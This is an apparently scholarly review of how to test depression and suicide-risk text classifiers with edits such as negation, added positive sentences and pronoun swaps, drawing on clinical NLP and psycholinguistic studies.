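*Don't Let Notes Be Misunderstood* (Gkotsis, Velupillai and colleagues, 2016) addresses how to classify a clinician's mention of suicide as affirmed or negated. The researchers drew 5,000 random records from a large mental health provider in South London and kept all 6,066 sentences containing "suicide" or a related word. Annotators marked 3,125 of these (51.5%) as negated.

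A second annotator labelled 1,244 of the sentences and agreed with the first on 97.9% of them (kappa 0.93). That is much better than the 0.58 to 0.65 for relevance in the eRisk data, probably because the question was much narrower. Gkotsis and colleagues told the annotators to look only for linguistic negation, so "low risk of suicide" counted as affirmed, as did any non-negated mention of a relative's suicide. The labels are therefore a poor guide to who is in danger, but the task is a good model for validating reversals, because people can judge whether a text denies a symptom more consistently than they could probably judge whether its writer is well.

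The detector parses each sentence into a tree of phrases. Starting from the word "suicide", it removes clauses unrelated to that word and checks whether a negation governs what remains. If that check is inconclusive, it counts the negation words from a list of 15 terms. It treats an odd count as negated and an even count as affirmed, so two negatives cancel out.

Gkotsis and colleagues compared it with two existing tools. NegEx, ConText's predecessor, looks for negation words within six words of the condition. pyConTextNLP is a Python program based on ConText, and they ran it with two word lists.

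| Tool | Accuracy | Share of affirmed mentions found | Share of "affirmed" results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 91.9% | 94.6% | 89.4% |
| NegEx | 93.0% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| pyConTextNLP, NegEx word list | 93.7% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| pyConTextNLP, new detector's word list | 83.2% | 86.0% | 80.7% |

All four beat the 51.5% a program would get by always answering "negated", but the grammatical analysis didn't improve overall accuracy. Compared with the best version of pyConTextNLP, the new detector found 49 more affirmed mentions but misread 159 more denials as affirmations. A service mainly worried about missing somebody might accept that trade. The word list mattered more than the program, since the same program lost more than 10 points when the list changed. Accuracy also fell on longer sentences. Gkotsis and colleagues acknowledge that their results somewhat overestimate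 how well the method would work in practice.

### Later systems

Later systems attempt harder versions of the task, but their accuracy is not obviously higher. *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database* (Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues, 2018) describes rules for the phrase "suicidal ideation" and its variants. In 500 mentions, the rules found 265 of the 302 (87.8%) that showed the patient had such thoughts, and 91.7% of the mentions they flagged were flagged correctly.

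Their separate detector for suicide attempts had trouble with text that neither affirms nor denies an attempt, such as the heading "Past suicide attempts" or an unanswered question on a form. In an early check of 100 annotations, only about two-thirds of the attempts it flagged were real. A filter for headings and questions helped raise this to 82.8% in the final evaluation, in which the detector found 98.2% of the real attempts. A tester who works with clinical notes should therefore expect some mentions to be affirmed, some denied, and some neither.

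Velupillai and colleagues tried to classify whole patients, and their best word lists reached an F1 of 82–83% on 100 test patients aged 11 to 17. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct. The program labelled a patient as suicidal if at least one document affirmed suicidality, so a single misread sentence could change the result for a record with dozens of documents. Velupillai and colleagues blame many of the false alarms on forms, paragraphs of general advice and mentions of relatives.

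Outside mental health, the systematic review *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* reports an F1 of about 0.90 for rule-based context detection, often after customisation. A French version of ConText, described in *SIFR annotator*, reached 84–86% for negation, 89–92% for past conditions and 79–91% for someone else's conditions, though one of the two test sets for the last category had only six sentences. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) found no clear evidence that statistical methods beat ConText. It cites only one comparison, so whether today's large language models do better is an open question.

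### Language models and the word "not"

Language models don't depend on a hand-written list of triggers, but they still make mistakes with negation. Otmakhova and colleagues tested models on pairs of texts, one original and one edited, and measured how often a model was right about one version and wrong about the other. For sentiment in film reviews, this happened in an average of 19.1% of negation pairs across eight models, compared with 5.6% over all 17 types of edit.

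GPT-5, the newest of the eight models, was not much better than the rest at 16.7%. BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, had 22.9%. Warning GPT-5 that the text had been modified to include a negation did not change its sentiment result. Increasing model size helped only up to a point. On school mathematics problems, the figure for Llama 3.1 fell from 22% with 8 billion parameters to 17% with 70 billion, but was 18% with 405 billion.

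The 19.1% is not an error rate, because it includes pairs in which the model was wrong about the original and right about the edit. Each figure comes from about 100 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 10.5% to 25.4%. The annotators agreed only moderately about the sentiment of the negated reviews (Krippendorff's alpha 0.54), so some of the models' apparent mistakes are debatable. GPT-5 is also now more than a year old. Still, the same models did much better on most other edits to the same kind of text, so negation seems to be a particular weakness.

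In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) found larger effects in ethical dilemmas. They asked 23 models whether they agreed with a proposed decision in each of 14 scenarios. Each decision came in four forms, including "They should do it" and "They should not do it". A model that agrees with the first ought to disagree with the second. Elkins and Chun converted every answer into support for or opposition to the action, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest rates of support across the four forms. The gap ranges from 0, when the wording made no difference, to 1.

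Over 39,975 decisions, the mean gap was 0.52. It was 0.81 for small open-source models and 0.36 for commercial ones, both American and Chinese. Individual models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for a small version of OLMo 3, with GPT-5.1 at 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 0.23 in its reasoning version and 0.48 in its version without reasoning.

Elkins and Chun suggest that the fragile models respond to the action and ignore the "not". Their averages can be turned back into rates of disagreement, which make this easier to check:

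| Models | Disagreed with "should" | Disagreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-source | 71% | 80% |
| Commercial, US | 75% | 40% |
| Commercial, Chinese | 69% | 27% |

For a consistent model, the two figures add up to 100%. The small models' figures add up to 151%, which fits equally well with ignoring "not" and with tending to disagree with whatever the prompt proposes. The same ambiguity can arise in screening. If a classifier gives 0.9 to both "I feel hopeless" and "I don't feel hopeless", it may be ignoring the "not", or it may give 0.9 to nearly everything. Scoring a few neutral texts would show which explanation is right.

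Neither study tested a screening classifier, so the percentages don't carry over to screening for depression or suicide risk. But the studies show that a developer can't assume a capable general model will handle a reversal.

### How much a denial of suicidal thoughts reassures

There is a serious argument that a denial of suicidal thoughts should hardly lower the score, unlike the denials discussed so far, which were expected to lower it.

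Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies. About half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them when a health professional or researcher asked. Roughly half of the people who died by suicide and 30% of those who attempted it had denied such thoughts in the week or month before. In one study, nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later.

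Patients told researchers that they feared shame, stigma and being sent to hospital. Stigma was also the most common obstacle to an honest answer in *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, a survey of 306 students who had ever had suicidal thoughts. These students said they were most truthful with mental health professionals, so the same denial may be better evidence in a psychiatrist's notes than on a form for an employer.

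Other denials may depend on the exact wording of the question. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people answered "no" when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. When they were then offered a list of specific thoughts, 3% endorsed the most explicit one, 11% endorsed a more hesitant version and 38% endorsed only passive thoughts, such as a wish to disappear. Some may have answered the first question honestly because they didn't consider their thoughts serious.

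Most of these figures cover only people at risk, so they aren't enough to conclude that denial is worthless. A likelihood ratio also needs the figure for everyone else. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people. Of those who later died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, while 86% of those who did not die by suicide had expressed none.

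Here is what those two percentages would mean for 10,000 patients, if we assume that 100 of them will die by suicide:

| At assessment | Later died by suicide | Did not | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed suicidal thoughts | 41 | 1,386 | 2.9% |
| Did not express them | 59 | 8,514 | 0.7% |

Most of the deaths occur among people who did not express suicidal thoughts, so clinicians are right to stay cautious after a "no". But this group is six times as large as the group who did express them, and each person in it has about a quarter of the risk. Not expressing suicidal thoughts multiplies the odds of suicide by about 0.7, and expressing them multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A correct score for future suicide should therefore be clearly lower after a denial than after the matching assertion, but only a little lower than the base rate. The suicidal-thought tests in DECK also need to distinguish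 these two comparisons.

The pooled odds ratio was 3.41, and three-quarters of the studies found a ratio of about 2 or more. However, the studies disagreed so much that the 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from 0.42 to 28.1. In some settings, people who express suicidal thoughts may even be at lower risk, perhaps because they get help, although the pooled data can't show the reason. McHugh and colleagues measured whether people expressed suicidal thoughts, and not expressing them isn't always the same as denying them. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a person who says "no" is at higher or lower risk than one who never mentions the subject.

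For present or past suicidality, the gap between assertion and denial is much wider. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 75% of the people who answered "yes" endorsed the most explicit thought, compared with 3% of those who answered "no". In *Methods and associations of suicidality in Kenyan high school students*, 51% of the students who said they had had suicidal thoughts also reported a past attempt, compared with 2.6% of those who said they hadn't. Students who hid suicidal thoughts may also have hidden an attempt, so the true gap is probably smaller, though it would take a great deal of concealment to close it completely.

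If a denial is weak evidence, a model could look for clues elsewhere in the text. Li and colleagues tried this by training a model on answers to a different question, about worries over physical health. It separated the high-risk participants from the others with an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result is limited because the high-risk group had only 13 people, all of whom had disclosed suicidal thoughts when asked directly. The study counted anyone who hid such thoughts as non-suicidal, so it couldn't show whether the method finds people who deny them.

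### Negation words as a sign of distress

Another complication is that people in distress may use more negation, whatever they are negating. In *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, Efe, Baldofski and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "no", "not" and "never" in the messages of 6,962 users of a German crisis chat for people up to the age of 25. These words made up 3.8% of an average user's text. Their frequency correlated with suicidality (0.18) and self-harm (0.12), as recorded by the counsellors.

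Both correlations are small, and for depression the sign was reversed (−0.06). The count also includes every negation in a user's chats, such as "I can't cope with school" and "no, I'm not thinking about suicide", so the result doesn't show that denials in particular are a warning sign. It therefore doesn't support raising a score when "I feel hopeless" becomes "I don't feel hopeless".

A model trained on such chats could still learn the association. An inserted "not" would then raise its suicidality score slightly, while the change in meaning should lower it. A tester can detect this by negating a sentence unrelated to any symptom, for example by changing "I live near the station" to "I don't live near the station". If the score rises by 0.05 in this invariance test, a fall of 0.10 after a real reversal probably understates the model's response to the denial itself.

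## Adding a positive or symptom-free sentence

Adding a positive sentence leaves the complaint in the text, so there is much less reason to expect a lower score than after reversing a symptom statement, which removes the complaint. In the post about hopelessness and a sleepless month, adding a sentence about a lovely lunch doesn't cancel either symptom.

### Three kinds of addition

How much an added sentence should change the score depends on how it relates to the symptoms. Here are three sentences a tester might add to that post.

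| Kind of addition | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a stated symptom | "I feel hopeful about the future." | The writer's mood is mixed or has changed, or one of the statements isn't sincere |
| Denies a symptom that the post doesn't mention | "My appetite is fine." | The writer probably lacks one further symptom |
| Cheerful, with no bearing on any symptom | "My sister passed her driving test!" | Almost nothing about the writer's symptoms |

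Contradictions are the hardest to judge because the post now asserts both hopelessness and hope. A tester can avoid the problem by making clear that the hope came later. For example, "Since Monday I've felt hopeful again" describes an improvement, so a score for present state should fall.

A sentence can also easily end up in the wrong row. The lovely lunch is slight evidence against both poor appetite and loss of pleasure, because it shows someone enjoying a meal, even though it may look merely cheerful. *DepressLLM* (2025), which describes a language model for detecting depression in personal narratives, includes two of the model's explanations that show the difference. One lists a participant's joy in their grandchildren as a sign that the depression isn't severe, which is reasonable because loss of pleasure is a symptom. The other lists support from a daughter, which may help someone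 cope but doesn't show that any symptom is absent.

### What each sentence could do to a PHQ-9 result

The PHQ-9 illustrates these differences because it gives a symptom count as well as a total score. A symptom counts if it scores 2 or 3 points, except that thoughts of death or self-harm count if they are present at all. Kroenke and colleagues explain that if at least one of the symptoms is low mood or loss of interest, five or more indicate major depression and two to four indicate "other depression".

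Suppose the writer of our post would answer as follows:

| Item | Points | Counts as a symptom? |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 2 | Yes |
| Feeling down, depressed or hopeless | 3 | Yes |
| Poor sleep | 3 | Yes |
| Low energy | 2 | Yes |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 0 | No |
| Feeling bad about oneself | 2 | Yes |
| Trouble concentrating | 1 | No |
| Slowed down or restless | 0 | No |
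| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | No |
| **Total** | **13** | **5 symptoms** |

If "I feel hopeful about the future" means the writer has some better days, the answer on low mood might be 2 instead of 3. The total drops to 12 and the count stays at five. If the low mood has gone completely, the total drops to 10 and the count to four, which changes the result from major depression to other depression. The writer still reaches the usual screening cut-off of 10.

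The sentences about appetite and the driving test don't change anything in this table. But a classifier doesn't have the writer's answers, so the appetite sentence can still be informative. Suppose a post establishes four symptoms, including low mood, and each of the other five has an independent 30% chance of being present. The probability that the writer has at least one more symptom, and therefore major depression, is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Ruling out the appetite symptom lowers it to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If the post had already established five symptoms, ruling out a sixth wouldn't affect the diagnosis.

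A sentence about one item can change the total by at most 3 points out of 27, and the count by at most one. Kroenke and colleagues call a patient's response to treatment clinically significant only if the total falls by at least 5 points. "I'm sleeping well and have plenty of energy" covers two items and could change the total by 6 points, so testers should keep such sentences separate from those about one symptom.

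### "Should not rise" or "should fall"

In CheckList's original version of this test, Ribeiro and colleagues required only that the sentiment score not fall, so an unchanged score passed. The equivalent for depression is that the score should not rise.

The stronger claim, that the score should fall, holds only if the added sentence has a likelihood ratio below 1 among people who have written the same complaint. There is some evidence that the ratio is slightly below 1 in general. *DepFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the sentiment of 9,234 utterances from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The model labelled 30.0% of the depressed participants' utterances as positive, compared with 35.2% of the other participants' utterances.

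That gives a ratio of 0.85. If the same ratio held for people who had already described symptoms, one positive sentence would lower a score of 0.85 to 0.83, so a test that required a fall of more than 0.1 would fail a correct model. The paper calls sentiment "strongly coupled" with diagnosis, but its chi-square statistic of 38.03 corresponds to an association of only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier could still use the difference over a whole interview, because each participant contributes dozens of utterances.

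Suicide-related posts may not differ in sentiment from other posts. In *Towards Intention Understanding in Suicidal Risk Assessment with Natural Language Processing*, Ji (2022) ran an automatic sentiment tool on suicide-related and control tweets. The tool rated each tweet on four scales, including overall sentiment and temper, and the two groups had similar distributions on all four. Ji also cites a Reddit study in which sentiment did not vary significantly between posts at different levels of suicide risk. The tool may be too crude to detect a real difference, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a cheerful tweet as evidence of safety.

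Mixed posts are also fairly common. In the Reddit data of *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (2024), 3.6% of posts contained both positive and negative emotion words and 8.7% contained only negative ones, so about 29% of posts with a negative emotion word also had a positive one. The share of mixed posts whose overall sentiment was positive was similar in the depression and control groups.

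A model can nevertheless learn to treat depression as the opposite of cheerfulness. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates depressive from non-depressive text and works as a graded scale of how negative a text is. The method uses other directions for particular symptoms. The scale perfectly separated 51 clinical excerpts from 9 positive ones, though both sets had helped to define it. On new text the gap was small, with a median of 0.229 for naturalistic excerpts and 0.218 for descriptions of happy moments, and the paper warns against using the scale alone to classify single excerpts. A classifier that relied on such a scale would lower its score for the driving test even though every symptom remained.

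### Positive sentences from people in distress

Suicide notes show that positive language and severe distress can occur together. In *Cognitive networks detect structural patterns and emotional complexity in suicide notes*, Stella, Swanson and colleagues (2022) found 1,054 different positive words and 426 negative ones in 139 notes. They counted each word once, however often it appeared, and classified words using a dictionary of pleasantness ratings, so a "positive" word need not express happiness. Words in the closing sentences were more strongly associated with sadness and fear, but also with joy and trust, than words in the rest of the notes.

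Stella and colleagues also looked at groups of three linked emotion words. In the suicide notes, 49% of the groups mixed positive and negative words, compared with 31% in lists of recent emotions from people without symptoms of depression, anxiety or stress. Some of this gap may be due to the difference between a letter and a list of ten words rather than to suicide. A simpler measure, based only on neighbouring emotion words, showed no difference.

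The subject of the positive words seems to matter. Teixeira, Talaga and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing semantic and emotional structure of suicide notes with cognitive network science*, studied the same notes and found that positive ideas clustered together, while the writers' descriptions of themselves were mostly negative and sad. "Love" was a central word and linked the writer to other people, and its associations combined joy and trust with sadness. Praise for a sister is therefore weaker evidence of the writer's wellbeing than a positive statement about themselves.

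Adding a positive sentence may sometimes justify a higher score. Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya (2020), in *CEASE, a Corpus of Emotion Annotated Suicide notes in English*, labelled sentences from about 205 suicide notes with 15 categories, six of them positive. Their example of thankfulness is "i am deeply grateful for all your kindness". If a tester added that sentence to a post about hopelessness, a careful reader might well become more worried, because it sounds like a goodbye. A test that requires the score not to rise should therefore exclude thanks, apologies and declarations of love, at least when the target is suicide risk.

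A classifier trained on Reddit may handle loving or grateful sentences poorly. *Cognitive network science quantifies feelings expressed in suicide letters* (2021) found that suicide notes prominently express love, which is missing from the mental-health boards it studied. None of these studies gives a likelihood ratio for a loving or grateful sentence, which would require comparable messages from people who were not suicidal.

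Another reason for caution is that people with depression may conceal it. *#MyDepressionLooksLike*, an analysis of tweets under that hashtag, found 236 about hiding depression, often with smiles and jokes. In *The experience of loneliness among young people with depression*, a review of interview studies, young people describe acting cheerful for their families. Only 40 of 176 respondents (22.7%) in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* thought their recent low mood would be evident from their public posts.

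These accounts apply most directly to posts that contain only good news. In our example the writer has already disclosed hopelessness, so they are less likely to be using the cheerful sentence to hide symptoms. Possible concealment is a good reason not to score an entirely cheerful post near 0, but a weaker reason to prevent a small fall in the score when a cheerful sentence follows an open complaint.

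### How extra text can lower a score by itself

If the score falls after a tester adds a positive sentence, the cause may be the added length rather than the positive content, because almost any extra text can lower the score.

The simplest mechanism is *dilution*. Imagine a classifier that scores each sentence separately and averages the results. A post has three sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so its overall score is 0.80. The tester then adds either a positive sentence that scores 0.1 or a neutral one that scores 0.3:

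| Text | Calculation | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 | 0.80 | – |
| With the positive sentence | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.625 | 0.175 |
| With the neutral sentence | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 4 | 0.675 | 0.125 |

The neutral sentence produces 0.125 of the 0.175 fall, or about 71%. The positive content of the added sentence produces the remaining 0.05.

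If a post has *n* sentences with an average score of *m*, adding a sentence with score *s* changes the average by (*s* − *m*)/(*n* + 1). Any sentence that scores below the average lowers it, whatever the sentence is about. The effect shrinks as posts get longer. In a 30-sentence post with the same average, the positive sentence would lower the score by only 0.023.

A classifier that takes the highest sentence score instead of the average would stay at 0.9 after either addition. Many models process the whole post at once, and it is hard to predict how much the added sentence will dilute their scores without measuring it.

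*Truncation* can also affect the score. Many models accept only a fixed number of word pieces and discard the rest. Suppose the limit is 128, the post fills it exactly, and "I feel hopeless" comes at the end. If the tester inserts a ten-piece sentence at the start, the model loses the last ten pieces, including the symptom statement, and the score may drop sharply. If the tester adds the sentence at the end, the model discards it and the score can't change, so the model would pass the test without having processed the edit.

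Position can also matter within the limit, because a model may give more weight to the opening or closing words. In *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories* (2024), shuffling sentences between posts changed accuracy by about one percentage point in the comparisons it reports. But scores may have moved considerably without crossing the cut-off, and accuracy would not reflect those changes.

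### The neutral-sentence control

To separate the effect of good news from that of extra text, the tester needs a second edit: a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. Write *x* for the original post, *x*₊ for the post with the positive sentence and *x*₀ for the post with the neutral one. The total change then splits into two parts:

*f*(*x*₊) − *f*(*x*) = [*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*)] + [*f*(*x*₊) − *f*(*x*₀)]

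The first bracket is the effect of adding text, and the second is the effect of that text being positive. In the example, the total change of −0.175 is the sum of −0.125 from the first bracket and −0.05 from the second. The "should not rise" rule should apply to the second bracket, so the condition is *f*(*x*₊) ≤ *f*(*x*₀) + 0.1.

Without the control, dilution can hide a failure. Suppose the averaging classifier wrongly treats the positive sentence as a sign of depression and scores it 0.75. The post's overall score would be 0.7875, slightly below the original 0.80, so the model would pass a test that compares only those two numbers. But it would fail a comparison with the neutral version, because the post's score would be 0.1125 higher than that version's.

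The first bracket is also worth reporting. If an irrelevant sentence lowers the score by 0.125, the model fails an invariance test, and people who write long posts may get lower scores than people who describe the same symptoms briefly.

*Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) applies similar reasoning to classifiers that use word counts by psychological category. To test whether the categories' psychological content is responsible for a change in performance, it replaces the counts with substitutes that keep some of their statistical properties. If the classifier performs as well with the substitutes, the psychological content wasn't responsible for the change.

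The control sentence should match the positive sentence's length in word pieces, since those determine truncation, and share as much of its wording as possible. For "I had a lovely lunch with my sister today", a good control is "I had lunch with my sister at noon today". Both begin with "I" and mention a meal with family, so a response to the pronoun or to social contact can't explain a difference in their scores. Using "The library closes at six on Thursdays" as the control would leave both explanations open.

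A single neutral sentence may affect the score in its own way, so it is safer to average the results over several, testing each pair at the start, middle and end of the post. In DECK, Novikova and Shkaruta add symptom-free sentences only at the end, and their check on text length doesn't include a neutral sentence.

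## Changing who the sentence is about

Changing "I feel hopeless" to "She feels hopeless" attributes the hopelessness to someone else and also removes the word "I". Depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" slightly more often than other people. The score can therefore fall because the model distinguishes the writer's symptoms from someone else's, or merely because it associates "I" with depression.

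If a score is about the writer, changing the sentence to describe someone else's experience is a good reason to require a clear fall in the score. The change also means the writer uses "I" less, but it is less clear that this difference in style should affect the score. That depends on how strongly the use of "I" is linked to depression, and on whether the link holds for a single post.

### How much more often depressed people use "I"

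The link between depression and first-person singular pronouns is fairly well established in English, but it is small. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations from 3,758 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13, which means pronoun use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression. Many of the correlations were unpublished, and these were about as strong as the published ones, so publication bias probably doesn't explain the result.

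*Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) pooled data from 4,754 people in six American and German labs, using an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found a correlation of 0.10 between depression and the use of first-person singular pronouns. The correlation held for "I" and "me" but not for "my", and it disappeared when people were communicating about something impersonal. A University of Arizona article about this research, *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress*, gives describing a picture as an example of impersonal communication and contrasts it with talking about a recent breakup.

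The same study found that the correlation between "I" and depression shrank substantially after controlling for negative emotionality, a general tendency towards bad moods. The link between "I" and negative emotionality did not shrink substantially after controlling for depression. Frequent use of "I" therefore seems to be a sign of general distress more than of depression in particular.

In the German crisis chats that Efe and colleagues analysed, first-person singular words made up 11.6% of an average user's text. The frequency of these words correlated with depression at 0.08 and with suicidality at 0.11. Each extra percentage point was associated with 1.05 times the odds of having any psychiatric symptom, after adjusting for age, gender and other types of words.

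Huang, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined interviews with 319 Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong in *Exploring the Role of First-Person Singular Pronouns in Detecting Suicidal Ideation*. They counted four grammatical forms of these pronouns separately, and all four were more common in people with current depression. Only the direct object, as in "Everyone hates me", was associated with suicidal thoughts. The size of that association is very uncertain, because just 38 people reported such thoughts and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from about 4 to 513. Models that used these counts and a few other grammatical features reached an AUC of 0.57, barely above chance.

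Some of the evidence may mix up style and meaning. *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media* (Lao, Lane and Suominen, 2022) studied 866 Reddit users and found that those rated at risk of suicide used more first-person singular words. But the raters had read the posts. A rater who reads "she wants to die" has less reason to worry about the writer than one who reads "I want to die", so the ratings could have created part of the association.

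### Where the link is weak or missing

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Suicide Risk and Emotional Distress in Chinese Social Media*, found no significant association between first-person singular words and either suicide risk or distress in 974 users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. They suggest that the Chinese "I" can also express group membership, so frequent use doesn't necessarily indicate self-focus.

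This null result is weak because only 49 of the users had severe depression. The analysis also chose automatically among 72 overlapping language measures. It could have dropped "I" because the broader category of personal pronouns, which normally includes "I", already captured the same information. That category did predict a higher suicide score.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling*, studied 735 online counselling sessions with 82 clients. Clients with higher depression scores used more negative emotion words but not significantly more first-person singular words (p = 0.28). Clients averaged about nine sessions each, so the study partly tests whether people use "I" more in their worse weeks. Comparing the same person across weeks is closer to what a tester needs than comparing different people, although the recruiters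 screened out people with severe problems.

Another possible explanation is that speakers of some languages often leave out "I". *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* suggests this for a null result in Korean patients, and *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* suggests it for Weibo. This can't be the full explanation, since Cantonese speakers also drop pronouns and Huang and colleagues still found a link with depression.

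One apparent counterexample is probably a mistake. *M.I.N.I.-KID interviews with adolescents* (Jarvers, Ecker and colleagues, 2024) compared 40 German adolescents with depression to 13 without. It reports that the healthy group used more first-person singular pronouns (206 against 88), but also that the depressed group used the word "I" 169 times, which is more than its supposed total of 88. Swapping the two totals would make them consistent with the "I" count, the direction of the statistical test and the discussion, so this study shouldn't count as evidence against the link.

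*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) presents the most serious challenge. The study compared the status updates of 868 American Facebook users, half of them Black and half White, with their PHQ-9 scores. The two groups were matched by age and gender. White users with more severe depression used "I" more. Black users showed no such relationship, even though their use of "I" varied from person to person about as much as White users' did.

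Rai and colleagues also trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from many language features, not just pronouns. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Training data | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Training on Black users' own posts didn't help. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook is very public and that Black users may save talk of mental illness for more private settings. In Gupta's *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, the psychologist Ryan Boyd suggests that the questionnaire itself may work poorly for some groups.

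Either explanation could be right, but neither makes "I" a safer clue for a classifier, since many classifiers learn from the same sources, public posts and questionnaire scores. Black users in the study also used "I" more overall, so a model that treats "I" as a sign of depression would tend to score them higher without getting better at finding which of them are depressed.

### Why a correlation across people says little about one edited post

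Style could reasonably have some effect on the score. If depressed people do use "I" more, a text that uses it less should get a slightly lower score, other things being equal.

The trouble is the word "slightly". The post "I feel hopeless about the future. I've barely slept this month." has 11 words, two of them first-person. Suppose its score is 0.85 and we remove both first-person words without changing whose symptoms they are. We can estimate the effect of style from the odds ratio of 1.05 per percentage point in two ways:

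| How we apply the odds ratio | Fall in first-person share | New score |
|---|---|---|
| To the 11-word post alone | 18.2 points | 0.70 |
| To an average user's whole chat (1,274 words) | 0.16 points | 0.849 |

Only the second calculation matches the data, because Efe and colleagues measured percentages over each user's whole chat. Percentages in very short texts are mostly noise. If 11.6% of someone's words are first-person singular, the share in an 11-word post will vary by chance with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, compared with only 2.5 points between users in the study. So two first-person words in such a post aren't much evidence that its writer uses them unusually often.

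Applying the correlation to a swap is also a problem because the correlation is about how much people talk about themselves over hundreds or thousands of words. Somebody describing a sister's depression writes "she" because of the topic, and may talk about themselves constantly the rest of the time.

A test therefore shouldn't require the score to fall just because the style changed. If the edit removes "I" but the symptom is still the writer's, it is best to expect the score to stay within the usual tolerance.

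### What surrounds the pronoun

The words around "I" may be more informative than how often it appears. *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity* (Ren, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using messages from 94 clients of Talkspace, an online therapy company, to predict whether a client's PHQ-9 score that week was 10 or more.

They used MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on mental-health posts from Reddit. It gives every word piece an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "I" gets different numbers in "I feel hopeless" and "I played basketball". One classifier used only the average embedding of "I", "me", "my", "myself" and "mine", and another used BERT's standard summary of the whole text.

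| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average embedding of first-person words | 0.638 |
| Standard summary of the text | 0.509 |
| Percentage of first-person words | 0.40 |

The percentage did worse than chance. Among the messages that Ren and colleagues quote, the one with the most uses of "I" came from the least depressed client, who was describing how well things were going.

The advantage of the pronoun embeddings disappeared when the researchers also trained MentalBERT on the task (AUC 0.635, against 0.636 for the standard summary). The test messages were later messages from the same clients as the training messages, so the models may partly have recognised individual people. An AUC of 0.638 also isn't impressive. Still, the results fit the view that a good model should respond to what writers say about themselves, not to the word "I" itself. Ren and colleagues didn't swap any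 pronouns, so we don't know whether their classifier would have handled "She feels hopeless" correctly.

### Building a clean swap

Finding every "I" and replacing it with "he" rarely works. Consider this invented post:

"I haven't slept properly for weeks and I hate myself for it. Last night I told my wife, 'I can't do this any more.' She said, 'You need to see someone.' I don't know what to do."

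Replacing only the pronouns gives "He haven't slept properly" and "he hate himself", and a model might change its score just because the grammar is wrong. The replacement also changes the quotation to "He can't do this any more", which sounds as if the husband is talking about another man.

A more natural version has the wife writing the post as his carer:

"My husband hasn't slept properly for weeks and he hates himself for it. Last night he told me, 'I can't do this any more.' I said, 'You need to see someone.' He doesn't know what to do."

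The tester has to make several decisions to get there.

| Original | Carer's post | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I haven't slept | My husband hasn't slept | Readers need to know who "he" is, and the verb has to agree |
| I hate myself | he hates himself | The verb and "myself" both have to change |
| I told my wife | he told me | The wife is now the writer |
| "I can't do this any more" | No change | Inside the quotation, "I" still means the husband |
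| She said | I said | The wife is now the writer |
| I don't know what to do | He doesn't know what to do | Otherwise the carer would be describing her own helplessness |

The hardest part is keeping track of which words refer to the same person (*coreference*). "My sister says I look tired" could become "Her sister says she looks tired", but then it is unclear which woman looks tired. Using a name, or changing the sister to a brother in both versions, solves the problem. Contractions also need care, because "I've" becomes "she's", which can also mean "she is".

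Not every "I" should change. In "I think I'm getting worse", the first "I" identifies who holds the opinion and the second identifies who has the symptom, so a good swap changes only the second, giving "I think she's getting worse". After the swap, someone who hasn't seen the original should read the new text and write down who has each symptom, perhaps after a quick first check with ConText.

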